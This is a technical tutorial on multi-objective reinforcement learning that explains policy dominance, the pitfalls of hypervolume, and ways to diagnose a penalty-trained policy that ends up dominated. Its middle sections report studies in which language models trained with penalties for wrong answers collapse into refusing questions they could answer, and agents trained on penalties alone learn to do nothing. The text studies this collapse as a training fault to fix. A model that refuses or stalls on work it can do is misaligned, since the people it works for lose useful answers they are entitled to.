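Using margins makes it possible to drop Stay, but dominance up to a margin is not transitive. Given three successive versions of an agent, the second can dominate the first up to a margin, and the third can dominate the second, even though the third does not dominate the first. A tester who drops the first two versions then loses the first even though the only remaining version does not dominate it. She should therefore check every dropped policy against the remaining ones at the end, and restore any that none of them dominates.

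### Hypervolume and other measures of sets

Papers on learning with several objectives often report one number for a whole set of policies, usually the *hypervolume*. To compute it for two scores, the researcher picks a reference point with poor scores, such as a return of 0 and a cost of 5. Each policy covers the rectangle between its own scores and that point, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

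Careful, at (8, 0), covers an area of 8 × 5 = 40. Fast, at (10, 4), covers 10 × 1 = 10. Together they cover 42, because only a 2 × 1 strip of Fast's rectangle lies outside Careful's. The combined area is a reasonable way to compare two sweeps, since finding an additional undominated policy increases it.

It is a poor way to compare two policies. Careful's area is four times Fast's, yet the two are incomparable. If the reference point is instead a return of 7 and a cost of 100, Careful covers 1 × 100 = 100 and Fast covers 3 × 96 = 288, so the order reverses. A policy that strictly dominates another has the larger area for every reference point that is worse than both of them, but a larger area at one reference point does not establish dominance. (The area of the pair does carry the information. If adding B to A leaves the area unchanged, and B is better than the reference point on both scores,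 then A weakly dominates B. But checking this amounts to comparing the two scores separately.)

A sweep can also have a larger hypervolume than another without its policies dominating the other's. Suppose one sweep finds only Careful, and another finds policies at (7.9, 0.1), (9, 2) and (10, 4). With the original reference point, the first sweep has a hypervolume of 40 and the second has 43.0. But no policy in the second sweep dominates Careful, and Careful dominates the policy at (7.9, 0.1).

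Noise also inflates the hypervolume. If a tester measures the same policy 20 times and enters each result as a separate policy, the lucky results increase the hypervolume and the unlucky ones do not reduce it. Long sweeps therefore look better than short ones, unless the tester selects the policies first and then computes the hypervolume from new episodes.

Other measures describe how well a set is spread out. Jiang and colleagues' method spaces penalty weights so that the results lie evenly along the front. They report both how even the results are and how close they come to the front. Closeness must be measured too, because dominated policies can also be evenly spaced. For example, policies at (0, 0), (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 3) are evenly spaced, but Careful dominates all four.

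## Finding out why a trained policy is dominated

Suppose a designer has trained the workshop robot at λ = 5, and the saved policy enters with probability p = 0.001 and is careful in q = 30% of its entries. It scores (0.0094, 0.0028), with task return first. She also has Careful from another run, and a test on fresh episodes confirms that Careful dominates the saved policy. At least five faults could explain why training produced a dominated policy, and they need different repairs.

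| Cause | What it predicts | Most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| The training objective differs from the evaluation | The better policy scores no higher on the training objective | Score both policies on it |
| Unfinished training | The scores are still improving | Continue training |
| Plateau | The scores look flat, but training escapes eventually | Continue for much longer and count the rare behaviour |
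| Local optimum | Small steps never escape, but training that starts at the better policy stays there | Start from the better policy |
| Policy class too narrow | The network cannot reproduce the better policy | Train the network to imitate it |

More than one of these can hold at once. The checks below run roughly from cheap to expensive.

### Scoring both policies on the training objective

The designer scores both policies with the training program's reward code, using the same λ, discount factor, time limit and randomness bonus (if there was one) as in training. The saved policy gets −0.0046 and Careful gets 8. The objective ranks the two correctly, so the saved policy is dominated because training failed to maximize the objective.

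Suppose instead that the program had counted each opening of the door as 2 units of cost. Careful would then get 8 − 5 × 2 = −2 and the saved policy about −0.015. Staying outside would be the right policy for a wrongly specified objective, so the designer should fix the cost before doing more training.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, report a case of this kind. When they trained language-model agents on a penalty alone, with no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero on every seed. Doing nothing is a maximum of that objective. They add that a program that compares attempts at the same task can behave this way even with a task reward. If every attempt fails, the task rewards are equal and cancel, which leaves only the penalty to learn from. (A coding agent carried out the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' direction, so the results deserve some caution until others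 repeat them.)

Reading the reward code may not be enough, because the training algorithm can transform the rewards afterwards. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) studies language models that earn 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for refusing. At λ = 4.5, answering pays only if the model is right more than 82% of the time. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If one of G responses is an answer and the rest are refusals, the answer's advantage is √(G − 1) when it is right and −√(G − 1) when it is wrong, whatever λ is. Once answers are that rare, training favours answering any question the model gets right more than half the time. At 60% accuracy, training therefore favours answering even though each answer loses 1.2 on average under the original rewards.

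### Continuing training

If a policy is dominated only because training stopped early, more updates will keep improving its scores. The designer should restore the original step size before running them, because many programs shrink it towards zero, and any policy then appears to have converged.

Exact training with a step size of 0.1, starting from the saved policy, needs about 9,800 more updates before the robot is careful in 95% of its entries. The robot's task return stays below 0.1 for the first 9,600 of these updates, so a designer who stopped after 5,000 would wrongly conclude that the policy had converged.

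A run by Che and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B followed a similar course. By step 10 the model had almost stopped answering questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering them stayed near 1 in 10,000 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The mean recovered only to 0.65, so the model still refused many of these questions. This was a single run, and three runs on the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B had not recovered by step 8,000.

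The total reward is a poor guide during such a wait. As a model refuses more, it incurs fewer penalties, so its average reward rises towards 0, which looks like progress. The designer needs to record separately how often the model answers, or how often the robot enters.

An escape proves that the policy was on a plateau. Failure to escape is only weak evidence against one, since the robot that began at q = 0.02 would need about 900 billion updates to escape.

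### Gradients and counts

The softmax inputs u and v set p and q. At the saved policy, the slopes of L₅ with respect to u and v are both below 0.005 in absolute value. Measuring the slope in u to within 20% takes about 105,000 episodes, and a batch of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no entry.

Even a perfect measurement of a small gradient would not distinguish a plateau from a local optimum, because the gradient can be small at both. A robot with p = 0 and q = 0.2, for example, is at a local optimum and has a gradient of zero.

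The designer learns more by counting what the saved policy does. In 10,000 episodes, the robot enters the workshop about 10 times and is careful about 3 of those times. She can then start 1,000 episodes inside the workshop. The robot is careful in about 300 of them, for a penalized return of 8 each, and fast in about 700, for −10 each. The network can therefore already produce careful behaviour, and its penalized return is 18 higher than that of fast behaviour. Training is slow because the robot so rarely enters the workshop. If none of the 1,000 episodes had been careful, there would have been no careful behaviour to reinforce, and the designer would have had to supply examples.

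Che and colleagues did the equivalent with Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 questions it had been good at. Within ten steps of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, with all three seeds. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. (The refusing model makes no errors, so a model that answers with 95% accuracy does not dominate it, but on these questions it does better on the penalized objective.)

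The training data also contained hard questions, on which refusing is advantageous. To test whether these caused the collapse, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions only and kept the same random numbers. The median on the easy questions stayed at 1.000. At the end of training, the length of the task gradient was 0 in the collapsed model and 108 in this control.

The KL penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the collapse. If p is the probability of answering and u is the softmax input that sets it, the gradients of the reward and the KL penalty with respect to u both contain the factor p(1 − p). So when p is nearly 0, the pull back towards the starting model vanishes along with the reward gradient.

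### New seeds

Suppose most seeds end at Stay but one reaches Careful. Then the network can represent Careful and training at λ = 5 can find it, so the other runs failed to find it. The successful robot may have started with a higher q.

Chance during training also matters. In the model of Patel and colleagues, an agent that follows the average behaviour never leaves the bad end state once it is there. In simulations with 900 inputs, however, random fluctuations occasionally moved an agent to the good state.

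Repeated failures to find a better policy don't prove that none exists. If each seed has a 5% chance of succeeding, there is a 36% chance that 20 seeds will all fail. Twenty failures are compatible, at the 95% level, with a success rate of up to 14%. If every seed shares the same flaw, such as a low initial q, adding seeds won't help.

### Starting from the better policy

The designer can warm-start training by loading the better policy and continuing at λ = 5. At p = q = 0.99, the slopes are 0.077 for u and 0.18 for v, so training moves the robot further towards Careful. This rules out a narrow policy class as the cause and shows that the training method can keep the better policy when it starts there.

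If the policy stays put during training, that is weak evidence by itself, because a network whose probabilities are near 0 or 1 changes slowly wherever it is. So she should also start training from a nearby policy. If she starts at p = q = 0.9, exact training raises the penalized objective from 5.6 towards 8.

Leaving is ambiguous too. Another policy may score higher on the training objective, which the first check would have revealed. But noise in the updates can also drive an agent away from the policy that scores higher. In the model of Patel and colleagues, a large enough penalty makes the bad end state the only one, so even an agent that starts out good ends up there.

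If the better policy uses a different network, the designer first has to copy it by recording what it does in many situations and training her own network to imitate it. In the workshop whose two halves look identical, the robot with one bit of memory takes fast and careful actions equally often for the same camera image, so a memoryless network trained to imitate it scores (8.6, 2) instead of (9, 2). The designer can close that gap by adding memory, but not by more training. A failed copy only suggests that her network can't represent the better policy, since imitation can also fail for lack of data or training.

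### Lower penalties and gradual schedules

If the designer lowers λ to 1 at the saved policy, every entry becomes worthwhile. Exact training brings p back to one half after about 1,500 updates, and q passes 5/9 about 20 updates later. She can then restore λ = 5, and the robot still reaches Careful. Training from scratch at λ = 1 is faster. If the robot ends at Careful and stays there at λ = 5, the original run was stuck at a policy it could have avoided.

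Designers of walking robots have used schedules of this kind for years. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) multiplies its cost terms by a curriculum factor. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) multiplies its penalties by a factor that rises slowly from 0 to 1, because the four-legged robot could otherwise learn to stand still, which satisfied several of them. *GeCCo* (2025) starts some penalties at 0 and increases them as the robot masters harder levels. A designer with a cost limit can instead start with a looser limit and tighten it during training. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a multiple of the final limit and tightens it in equal steps, so that the agent does not settle in a safe region before it has explored.

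*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) compared such a schedule with training on the full reward from the start. The reward was (1 − w) times a task score plus w times a behaviour score for qualities such as smooth movement, equivalent to a penalty weight of w/(1 − w). The schedule kept w at 0 until the task score levelled off, then raised it to its target. With three seeds, average success on four robot-arm tasks at w = 0.25 was 97.6% with the schedule and 62.1% without it. A mobile robot's success was 65.8% with the schedule and 52.4% without it.

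On twelve other control tasks at w = 0.5, the schedule raised the average task score from 0.419 to 0.594 and the average full reward from 0.637 to 0.690. The full reward is the mean of the task and behaviour scores, so the average behaviour score must have fallen, from 0.855 to 0.786. On these averages, the scheduled policies do not dominate the others, but they score higher on the full reward, which both were meant to maximize. Training on the full reward from the start therefore fell short of the maximum.

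*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the first phase helps the second through the network's weights or through the stored experience. Resetting the weights at the switch removed most of the benefit, while deleting the stored experience made little difference, so the first phase helped mainly by providing a warm start. The 2026 paper, by contrast, calls reusing the stored experience critical for stability. The 2024 study also left collisions out of the mobile robot's penalties, because penalizing them had mainly hindered exploration without improving the final policies.

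A first phase with no penalty can backfire. At λ = 0 the workshop robot gets more reward by being fast, so it unlearns care. If it always enters, 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.1 lower q from 0.3 to about 0.005. A sudden jump to λ = 5 would then make it stop entering the workshop for good. The designer should keep λ between 0.5 and 2.5 during the early phase, where entering and being careful both increase the robot's reward, or raise λ slowly through that range.

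Sometimes the designer has to raise the penalty to free an agent. The agent with two indistinguishable decisions, for example, can be trapped only when λ is below 3. Sweeping λ both up and down covers both cases. Jiang and colleagues already start training at each new weight from earlier results. If the designer does this while raising λ from 1, the workshop robot is at Careful when λ reaches 5. If she does it while lowering λ from 10, a robot that began at Stay is still there at 5. When the two sweeps reach different objective values at the same λ, the run with the lower value did not find the maximum.

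### Exploration and demonstrations

The designer can also leave λ alone and change what the robot experiences by giving it demonstrations, which have to cover the whole episode. If she demonstrates only how to behave inside, and this raises q to 0.6 while p stays at 0.001, exact training still needs about 2,900 updates to reach q = 0.95. Demonstrations that start at the door also raise p, which reduces the number of updates far more.

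Li and Shi begin training with a few scripted examples of the compliant behaviour and give a small bonus whenever the agent complies. Across five seeds, the full method reliably produced agents that completed their tasks with almost no violations, while the penalty alone did not. They also recommend sampling some attempts from the untrained model before training starts, to see whether any of them makes partial progress. On software repair none did, so a reward for progress had nothing to reinforce.

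A bonus for randomness is the usual way to encourage exploration. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) tested such a bonus on a 5 × 5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a poorer one in another. They computed gradients exactly, which eliminated sampling noise. Without the bonus, training from about 25% of random initial policies still ended at a suboptimal one. None did when they added the bonus and gradually withdrew it.

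Adding the bonus late is less effective. Che and colleagues show that the bonus's gradient also vanishes as an action's probability approaches 0. For the saved robot, a bonus at the door would need a weight above about 0.67 just to stop p from falling further, and even then p would rise very slowly.

Training with demonstrations or added exploration can prove that a better policy exists by finding one. If it doesn't find one, the designer cannot tell whether no better policy exists or whether the examples were too few.

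### Interpolation and curvature

With two trained networks of the same design, the designer can also examine the objective between them. If θ_A and θ_B are their parameters, she evaluates

L_λ((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B)

for values of α from 0 to 1. In the gridworld of Ahmed and colleagues, the poor and the good policy both lay in flat regions, with a sharp valley between them.

A valley on this line proves that the first policy is a local optimum only if no other path avoids it. Between the saved robot and Careful (p = q = 0.99), L₅ falls from −0.0046 to about −0.0075 a tenth of the way along, passes 0 at a fifth, and then climbs to 7.7. Yet exact training escapes from the saved policy by a curved path on which q rises before p. The agent with two indistinguishable decisions has a single parameter, so it has no other path. At λ = 1 its objective falls from 2 at p = 0 to 1.6 at p = 0.2 before rising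 to 8, so small uphill steps cannot cross the valley.

To measure the surroundings of a single policy, Ahmed and colleagues move a small distance δ both ways along a random direction d:

L(θ + δd) − L(θ − δd) ≈ 2δ ∇L · d

L(θ + δd) + L(θ − δd) − 2L(θ) ≈ δ² dᵀHd

The first line gives the slope along d. The second gives the curvature, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If the objective falls both ways along every direction, the policy is at a local optimum. If it rises one way and falls by the same amount the other way, the policy is on a slope. If it barely changes, the region is flat.

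For a simulated hopping robot stuck at a poor policy, the curvature of the objective was detectably negative in about 84% of directions, which suggests a local optimum. When the policy's actions were made much more random, almost all the curvatures were within the noise, and the objective rose all the way along the line to a better policy. Similar paths were found for some other pairs of policies on this robot and on a walking one, but none for a simulated cheetah.

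These measurements miss a great deal in practice. Ahmed and colleagues used policies with only hundreds of parameters, and they warn that in larger networks random directions will probably miss some that matter. Rare behaviour also makes slopes hard to detect. Raising u by 0.1 at the saved policy changes L₅ by about −0.0005, but the standard error of L₅ after 10,000 episodes is 0.003, so the measurement would classify the policy as flat even though a slope leads out of it.
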